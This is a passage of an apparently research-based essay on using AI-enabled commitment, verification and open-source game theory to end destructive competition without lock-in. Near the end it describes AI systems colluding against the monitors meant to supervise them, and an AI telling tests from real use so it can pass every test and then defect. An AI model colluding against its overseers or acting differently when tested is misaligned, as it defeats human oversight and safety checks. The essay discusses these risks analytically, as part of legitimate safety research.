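# Can AI-enabled coordination and verification replace permanent institutions as a check on competition?

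## Why competition is used to argue for permanent institutions

Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people care about because actors who sacrifice it for advantage outcompete those who do not. A company that drops a costly safety check can undersell one that keeps it, and an army that lets its weapons fire without human approval may beat one that requires approval. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Some writers on the long-term future, and on artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, fear that if such competition continues long enough, it will produce a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. That fear can easily lead to the political conclusion that someone must stop the process and keep it stopped. This conclusion leads towards lock-in, or entrenchment, which means arranging institutions or values so that later people cannot change them, or can do so only with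 great difficulty.

Others reply that advanced AI could restrain competition without permanent institutions. If AI makes promises credible, lets rivals verify each other's compliance and makes deals easier to reach, rivals could agree to end destructive competition and renegotiate when circumstances change. The strength of this reply depends on what kind of competition people face and what currently prevents them from agreeing.

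Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, popularised the phrase "value erosion" in *AI Governance* (2020). He generalised the familiar worry that developers racing towards advanced AI will cut corners on safety, arguing that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers a reason to give up the value. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that once one group adopts an advantageous practice, the others adopt it too or lose their resources to the first.

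A formal model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives the narrower worry some support. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost all human work), and that unsafe development might end in catastrophe. Under those assumptions, intense competition can make the race riskier. But competition erodes a value only where firms gain by giving it up. Car buyers, for example, pay extra for safety and manufacturers advertise it, so competition among carmakers encourages safety.

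### Futures that nobody chooses

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi for the Center for the Governance of AI, gives a longer account of where this might lead. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition between actors steers somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future is bad. It excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, because the parties chose them, and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections or a regulated market.

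The historical example is farming. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that a mistake needs someone to make it, and no one at the time could have put the question to a vote.

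Modern life doesn't look much like a contest of that kind. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restriction probably slows their growth. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without an obvious competitive benefit. Assadi gives two reasons to think this may not last. People today live far above subsistence and can keep uncompetitive habits, but if finite resources limit total wealth, population growth may use up the surplus. Technology also currently changes too fast for any practice to become dominant before the conditions that favoured it are gone. If progress slows, the most competitive practices will have more time to spread. Both reasons rest on guesses about a distant future, and Assadi calls nearly all the specific material in the paper very speculative.

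An evolutionary future could become permanent in two ways. Technology might stagnate, so that whichever practices are most advantageous at that point stay advantageous indefinitely. Or competition might change what the competitors want. If software minds that people could copy and edit at will came to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions, versions that take more joy in work, or feel more fear of falling short, would spread and displace the rest. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness gives them no competitive advantage. By the time anyone is able to halt competition, they may no longer care about what it destroyed. Those who argue for entrenchment therefore consider it urgent, because halting competition too late would preserve the wrong values.

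### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent this. One is a world government with a monopoly on force, which could ban a harmful practice everywhere, however advantageous the practice was. Nothing close to one exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold civilian nuclear help from a state it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot make the state stop.

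Under strong multilateral coordination, the actors would restrain one another without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. On a much larger scale, governments agreed to limit the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

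The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. An actor whom nobody can conquer can safely ignore what rivals do. The Andaman islanders, for example, kept hunting and gathering for as long as farmers' ships could not reach them. Some futurists think the distances of outer space might one day protect whole civilisations in the same way.

Assadi turns the list into a calculation:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

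If, for illustration, each step has even odds, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and anyone who holds those odds should put at least 12.5 per cent on an evolutionary future. This is conditional on humanity neither going extinct nor losing control to AI first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of those happens, the figure falls to 10 per cent. Both figures are lower bounds because a safeguard can exist and still fail. A world government, for example, might never use its power, or might collapse.

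The bound depends on a substantial assumption, which Assadi states explicitly, that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. If it were only 60 per cent likely then, the bound would fall from one in eight to 7.5 per cent. Assadi defends the assumption by saying it is hard to see what else could prevent such a future. That is a reasonable argument but not a proof, and selection might happen to favour much of what people value.

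The conditional wording also matters because the safeguards can fail for the same reason. If distrust between states prevents a world government, it will probably spoil voluntary coordination too. If the first safeguard has a 1/2 chance of failing, and each of the other two has a 4/5 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound is 1/2 × 4/5 × 4/5, or 32 per cent. A more hopeful reader who gives each safeguard an 80 per cent chance of working, even after the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound below 1 per cent. So moderate confidence in each of three safeguards is enough to make the bound small. A small lower bound doesn't make an evolutionary future unlikely, because the actual probability could be much higher.

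### Competition that everyone would pay to end

Of the three conditions, coordination is the one that AI might plausibly make cheap. Whether it would be enough depends on what the competitors want, and the hopeful case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With the illustrative payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, with A's payoff first in each pair:

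| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But each would give up anything less than 2 points for an arrangement that reliably made both cooperate.

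In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called contests of this general kind negative-sum dynamics. Examples include an arms race, in which both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, and a race to settle space, in which everyone uses up resources for speed but would prefer to go slower. The remedy is coordination through credible, lasting commitments. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is difficult, but nobody in such a contest wants the waste, and he was optimistic about avoiding much of it.

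Carlsmith's harder case starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds, roughly, that good values are not an inherent disadvantage, because people who hold them can copy a rival's strategy and then use what they gain differently. A utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips would follow the same strategy until the last step, when one would make happy beings and the other would make paperclips. The assumption fails against a rival that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith's example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose could not match that pace without destroying it.

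A small change to the table shows why a deal does not help here. If A's payoffs stay the same but B has a locust's tastes, and so gets 5 from defecting whatever A does, both defect, and A gets 1 while B gets 5. Under mutual cooperation, A would gain 2 points and B would lose 2. Even if A could transfer points to B, A would have at most 2 to offer, and B would need more than 2 to come out ahead. No agreement leaves both better off. Perfectly credible promises and perfect inspection would not change this, because distrust is not what prevents a deal.

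Carlsmith conceded that the locust example is convenient, since he got to pick the rival, and that real competition may never produce a pure locust. A strong defensive advantage would also reduce the threat. But he listed milder handicaps that are more plausible, such as refusing to lie or cheat, having fragile humans to protect, or stopping to think while others act. He also argued that an agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a slight edge over one that values it only as a means, and that selection can work on slight edges.

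### Why the stop would have to last

Parties to a prisoner's dilemma can renew or rewrite their agreement for as long as they face each other, but locusts call for a lasting prohibition, because a ban that lapses gives no protection against a rival that appears the next year. Carlsmith's examples were bans on creating agents with locust-like values and enforced limits on expansion, reproduction or military build-up. Assadi similarly argues that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke into competing states would have covered only a small part of the time in which the Earth can still support life.

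AI might also provide the means to make institutions permanent. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values, without loss, far into the future. Assadi explains that digital systems could do this because they can correct copying errors, need not age or hand over to successors who disagree with them, and could be reset by their operators if their goals drifted. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. In his summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that he is not very confident they will happen.

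These arguments do not amount to a recommendation, and Assadi is wary of one because steps towards world government raise the risk of a global tyranny, which could be unusually stable. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that its subjects would have no free country to compare it with and its rulers would have no rival to fall behind. A footnote by Assadi adds that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising. Carlsmith compared suppressing future competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

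Critics of entrenchment object to losing the power to repeal something, not to its lasting a long time. One definition in the survey *What is lock-in?* counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That definition includes a popular law that voters could repeal in any year but never do, so it is broader than what the critics object to.

### What keeps rational parties from agreeing

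Negative-sum competition is puzzling because everyone involved would gain by ending it, yet often nobody does. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two sides dispute $100, and each can fight at a cost of $20 with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30 each to war. In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. That range exists as long as war costs something. Fearon allowed one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and Carlsmith's locust is such an agent.

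Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree on a deal within the range. The first is private information, meaning facts one party knows but the other cannot check, such as a party's true reserve price or strength. If both sides in the example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. Talking may not help, because each has a motive to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

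The second obstacle is the inability to commit. Fearon imagined two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated play doesn't solve the problem, because the loser of the first round is dead and can't retaliate. States face a similar problem when there is an advantage to striking first. Suppose war costs each side a fifth of the prize, and each side wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.25 if it waits. Each then needs more than 0.55 of the prize to stay peaceful, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often so large. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, and so aggravate other causes of war.

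He also considered whether wars happen because the thing in dispute, such as a throne, can't be divided, but he found this explanation less compelling. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems, so two obstacles remain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both obstacles to states racing to build AI far more capable than people, and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

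Assadi considers how technology might lower each of these barriers to agreement. The United States may struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing something that helps an attacker. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, might someday let states reveal only the facts relevant to a bargain. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone ever builds them, would let leaders demonstrate their resolve. To make their commitments credible, states could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for climate agreements. Cryptographic escrow without a bank already exists, though so far its typical users are criminals. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their agreements, or AI systems might show each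 other their code to prove what they will do. AI assistants might also cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it.

Assadi does not predict that any of this will work. Technology may help deceivers as much as it helps honest parties, and if future AI systems resemble today's, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than we learn about ourselves from our brains. Assadi thinks great confidence in either direction is premature, and the theory alone can't settle the matter.

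Even a technology that removed both obstacles might not be an adequate substitute for entrenchment. It might bind only the rivals who already wanted to stop, while the others carried on. Or it might create commitments that are too hard to undo. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit whoever made it, and a treaty that nobody can ever break constrains later generations as firmly as a permanent world government would. A proposal should therefore be judged on whether it restrains competition, including by rivals who would rather continue, and whether it leaves later people free to change course.

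## Programs that read each other's source code

Suppose that Fearon's two gunslingers, who had no way to make their promises credible, could act only through machines. Each writes complete instructions for his machine, and each machine can read the other's instructions before it acts. A gunslinger can then write the promise "I will hold my fire if you hold yours" into his machine's instructions, where the other machine can check it.

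Game theorists study this arrangement as an open-source game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The rules assume away many of the practical obstacles to keeping promises, such as the possibility that the program on display isn't the one that runs. The theory is a useful place to start because it isolates the question of whether fully readable and binding promises would be enough to end a prisoner's dilemma.

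### A promise written as a program

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it its standard form. His example has two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both prefer two open disks to two closed ones, but each would most like to keep their own disk closed while the other's is open, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

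Tennenholtz's solution uses John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore compare its own text with its rival's before acting. The simplest program of this kind, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose A and B both submit CliqueBot, with the payoffs from the earlier table (5, 3, 1 and 0). The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3 each. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's CliqueBot defects. B then earns 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates, instead of 3. The same is true for A, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

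The payoffs are the same as before, but the consequences of betrayal have changed. In the ordinary game, B can switch to defection while A keeps cooperating, and B collects 5. Here B can change what its program does only by changing the text, and A's program responds to the text before anyone acts. This works even when there is only one round, as with the gunslingers.

But CliqueBot is too brittle to be very useful. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that cooperation ends if one player adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. Changing a single character lowers both players' payoffs from 3 to 1. Two companies whose engineers independently wrote programs with identical behaviour would defect against each other. To avoid this, the players would have to agree beforehand on an exact text, and they still couldn't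 cooperate with anyone who used a different one. For that reason, Oesterheld (2018) considered this equilibrium unlikely to occur in practice in *Robust program equilibrium*.

A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent does and ignore how somebody wrote it. Researchers have found two ways to build one.

### Cooperation by proof

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works in three steps:

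1. Read the opponent's source code.
2. Search every proof up to some maximum length, in a fixed formal system of arithmetic, for one that shows that this opponent will cooperate with DupocBot.
3. Cooperate if the search finds such a proof, and defect if it does not.

DupocBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, because its search finds a short proof that the opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent that always defects, because a sound formal system cannot prove the false claim that this opponent will cooperate, so the search fails.

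When DupocBot meets its own copy, both cooperate, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This seems to require proving that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain, but Löb's theorem implies that a finite proof exists.

Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can therefore prove the conditional "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever a system of this kind proves that conditional about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So P has a proof, and both copies find it and cooperate.

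The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "L has a proof". Combining this with L gives a proof of P. We already know that if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is L itself, and we have proved it from what we already knew. L therefore has a proof, and P follows. The proof avoids the endless regress because it goes through L and never has to trace one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning.

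This argument allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* solves this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Once the limit is large enough, the proof DupocBot needs fits within it.

DupocBot is also safe to submit. It cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can earn 5 points by exploiting it. The most an opponent can earn is 3, which another DupocBot already earns. Extra comments or different variable names do not matter, because the proof is about behaviour.

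Someone who chose a rule because it looked cooperative could get the opposite of what they wanted. CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule, but two CupodBots defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. Löb's theorem explains this result too. If a short proof exists that CupodBot defects against its copy, both copies find it and defect. The theorem then implies that such a proof does exist, so both defect. Critch and colleagues had human institutions in mind as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws, and they concluded that the outcomes of even single games of this kind remain poorly understood.

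The search for a proof is also likely to fail outside carefully designed examples. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls formal verification of a program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". He recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and every program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs played at random without using their opponents' code.

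### Cooperation by simulation

The other fix is to run the opponent's program to see what it does. A naive version never finishes, because A's program starts by running B's, which starts by running A's, and so on. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability e. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round, then copies the opponent's previous move.

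When two copies of the program meet, each run either cooperates outright, with probability e, or starts another run one level down and copies its result. A decision takes 1/e runs on average. If e is 0.1, that is ten runs, and the chance that the chain continues past 50 is about half a per cent. The last run always cooperates and each run above it copies that result, so both players cooperate with certainty even though the length of the chain is random.

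An opponent that always defects gains only when the program cooperates outright. This happens with probability e and earns the opponent 5 points. Otherwise, the program copies the defection and the opponent earns 1. The opponent's average is 5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is less than the 3 points available from cooperating as long as e is less than one half.

| e | Average payoff to a constant defector | Average number of runs per decision |
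|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.20 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 100 |

The condition is somewhat stricter if the opponent can randomize. Suppose it cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the opponent's average payoff is 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q². If e is no more than one third, this payoff rises with q up to q = 1, so always cooperating is the best reply. But if e is 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. So with these payoffs, e has to be one third or less for the pair to be a program equilibrium.

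Lowering e leaves less to exploit but makes the program slower, and the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises the potentially long run times. The delay may not matter for a few lines of code, but it would if each run meant simulating a large organisation or a large AI system. In an interview on AXRP (episode *49*, 2026), Oesterheld discusses whether these programs are inefficient.

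The interview also discusses a weakness that Oesterheld's program shares with DupocBot. Both cooperate with an opponent that cooperates with everyone, though they could safely defect and take 5 points. Glass explains that this is dangerous because, when no defectors are around, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as conditional ones, so nothing limits their numbers, and the next defector can exploit each of them. Bárász and colleagues' remedy is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector.

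*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other, so rivals do not have to choose the same method. This is an advance on CliqueBot, which requires them to agree on the same program text.

Both programs address Fearon's commitment problem, but they can only partly address his other obstacle, private information. A program can show exactly how it will bargain without showing how strong its owner's army is. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theory to players who have private information and can make disclosure conditional, so that each reveals something only if the other does. Someone would still have to verify the information they disclosed.

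### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, translated the proof-based theory into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Readers don't have to trust those agents, because Lean rejects any faulty step, but they must still examine ten basic definitions to be sure the theorems mean what they appear to mean.

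The project settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, those words are interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, and DupocBot would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail. DupocBot then defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, which gives CupodBot the worst possible payoff.

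The same work showed that one of Critch and colleagues' published examples was wrong, and that a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length exists. It determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In these pairings, one program cooperates or defects only because its search for a proof failed. Its opponent then has to prove that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof always fits within the same length limit.

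AI can now contribute a great deal to this work, but the theory is still far from practical use. Two months is fast for a formal proof of this size, and 96,000 of the lines went into one general result that need not be proved again. But most of the twelve programs are only a few lines long, and a system that people would trust with a treaty or a large contract would be far more complicated.

### Seeing only part of the other program

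Real rivals seldom show each other everything. A company may let others query its AI system without revealing how it works, or outsiders may know only which firm made it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial transparency using eight small programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program no longer sees its opponent's code. It receives the probability that it is facing each of the eight, and it cooperates only if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which the researchers call caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, the program must be at least 80 per cent sure that it is facing one of those opponents.

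They measured transparency as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 gives as much information as a little under one and a half questions. The researchers also tried two kinds of signal. One makes programs that behave alike hard to tell apart, and the other does the same for programs whose code looks alike.

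The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed:

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs met at random and the more successful ones became more common. Every population at a transparency of 0.48 or above ended in full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in a few narrow ranges, where populations cycled without settling and both players cooperated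 in about a fifth of encounters.

The exact numbers apply only to the eight toy programs. The clean thresholds also depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high levels of caution it also appears and disappears at lower transparency. It seems encouraging that rivals willing to accept some risk could cooperate with much less than full disclosure, though those that insist on certainty would still have to reveal everything.

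Whether a signal about a program would reveal betrayal matters more than how much it reveals overall. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises between programs) produce the same outcomes as in the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is an AI system that others can test but cannot inspect. If the system can tell a test from the real interaction, it can pass every test and then defect in the real interaction, so even thousands of tests that reveal a great deal about it might not support any cooperation.

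The researchers wanted to understand cooperation because they were worried about AI systems colluding. Many plans for keeping AI safe have one system check another, and those plans fail if the two collude, which is the cooperative outcome of the game. Cooperation in an open-source game benefits the players but doesn't protect outsiders, so the same transparency that lets rivals end a wasteful contest can let them combine against whoever is supposed to supervise them.

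### The equilibrium nobody would choose

The reasoning behind CliqueBot also supports many outcomes besides cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome that gives every player at least their minimum payoff can result from a program equilibrium, provided the players could produce it by choosing or randomising their actions independently. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, because a player can always defect and earn at least that much. The programs follow the agreed plan when all the texts match, and punish anyone whose text differs. Tennenholtz's result resembles the "folk theorems" for repeated games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, reached a similar conclusion for conditional commitments between two players and called their potential "essentially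 unlimited".

Some of those outcomes are very unfair. Suppose both players submit a program that defects if the two texts differ. If the texts match, A cooperates every time and B cooperates with probability 0.4. A then earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and B earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to leave the deal even though B earns 3.5 times as much. The deal is also wasteful, because the two earn 5.4 between them when they could have earned 6 if both always cooperated.

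Letting programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, nothing A submits will earn more than 1, so A might as well do the same. Even if both players submit conditional programs, the rules they intend may not determine the outcome. As Glass notes, if each side's rule is to share only if the other would share, the rules are consistent with both sharing and with both taking everything.

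Some evidence suggests that competition among programs would select for cooperation without outside help. Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of their eight programs. With full transparency, all of them ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the researchers added two programs designed to cause trouble, one of which defects only against DupocBot, 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation, though 23 were stuck in mutual defection when the simulation stopped. Conditional cooperators did best in Glass's tournaments, where a language model interprets strategies written in ordinary English.

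I would not put much weight on this for rivals such as states or large companies. None of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs is built to hold out for an unequal deal like the one above, so the simulations could not show whether such a program would spread. A few powerful rivals also differ from a large population in which losing strategies gradually disappear. The findings are also mixed. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which AI agents that could inspect each other's workings learned by trial and error and failed to reach cooperative equilibria. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all of the gains. A player who can commit first has an obvious motive to do the same.

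Someone could also choose the rules of commitment so that only good outcomes remain. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary draft, claims that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Efficient outcomes can still be very unequal, however, and the protocol needs a designer whom all the players accept. Standards bodies and treaty conferences already do similar work, so the proposal would rely on existing institutions at the point where the players' interests conflict.

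The folk theorem also confirms that no such deal is possible with Carlsmith's locust. With the payoffs given earlier, the locust's minimum is 5, and it gets 5 only when it always defects. Its opponent's best reply is to defect as well.

### The program shown and the program run

Modern AI systems are not programs in the sense these theorems require. Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by training, and a person can learn very little about what a system will do from reading them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, and turn to simulation for that reason. But simulating a rival's AI requires a working copy of it. Sun and colleagues point out that owners may refuse to share their weights for privacy or commercial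 reasons, and that anyone who can repeatedly simulate another agent can use what they learn to exploit it.

One reply is to let the neural network write the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study language models that write short strategies in ordinary code, which opponents and regulators can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify without understanding the model's weights. The theorems would then apply again, provided that the submitted code determines what happens. If the model can override the code, the code gives opponents no more assurance than a promise would.

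Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proposed a different reply, similarity-based cooperation, in 2023. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses that number to set its probability of cooperating. A simple version cooperates when the similarity is high enough. Two copies then cooperate, but if one player switches to a very different program that defects, the other program defects too. The players can do this without proving anything about neural networks or understanding each other's weights, but they need a measure that detects the differences that matter. Two networks might give the same answers to a million ordinary questions and still differ on the one decision that would ruin the other side. In that case, the similarity score would be no better than the tests that a clever system can pass.

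The players must also know that the program they inspect is the one that will run. Tennenholtz's model assumes this, since a single computer receives both programs and executes them. In practice, a rival could publish a DupocBot and run a program that always defects. Sun and colleagues, who work mostly for cryptocurrency organisations and have an interest in the technology, describe two ways to prevent such a switch. The stricter is a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output. In 2023 such proofs were feasible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. The looser method, which was then more common, is to watch for cheating and punish it. This works badly when a single betrayal is worth more than any penalty, and they cite losses of $20 million from exploits of this kind.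 Attestation, in which hardware signs a report of which software it is running, may take less computation than such proofs.

Even a perfect proof of what the computer did would not ensure that anyone acted on its output. Tennenholtz states that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions. Software can transfer disk space or digital money directly, but withdrawing an army or closing a factory requires people to obey the output, and today that takes contracts, courts and governments. States have no court that can compel them, so an open-source treaty would leave them with much the same commitment problem unless they also handed control of the relevant weapons or money to machines.

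The working results so far are theorems and small programs, some with computer-checked proofs. Duclaux and colleagues say the theory needs much more work before it can apply to realistic AI systems. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside neural networks, but don't say when it might be good enough.

The theory is more favourable on the danger of lock-in. The commitment in Tennenholtz's game has to last only from the moment the players read each other's programs until the moment they act. They can submit new programs for the next decision. Parties who wanted to end an arms race without binding later generations could use programs that expire every year, and each side could inspect the replacement before agreeing to it. But the same mechanism would enforce a program with no expiry date just as well, and the folk theorem gives no reason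 to expect that rivals would choose the temporary one.

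## Language models offered contracts, mediators and visible code

The theorems about readable programs show that cooperation can be stable, but mutual defection is stable too, so they don't predict which outcome real players would reach. Researchers have begun to investigate this by having language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play such games. If AI is to make bargains easy to make, models like these would probably draft and carry out many of them.

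### Six models and four ways to make a deal

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, testing each with the same six AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. They told every model to maximise its own points.

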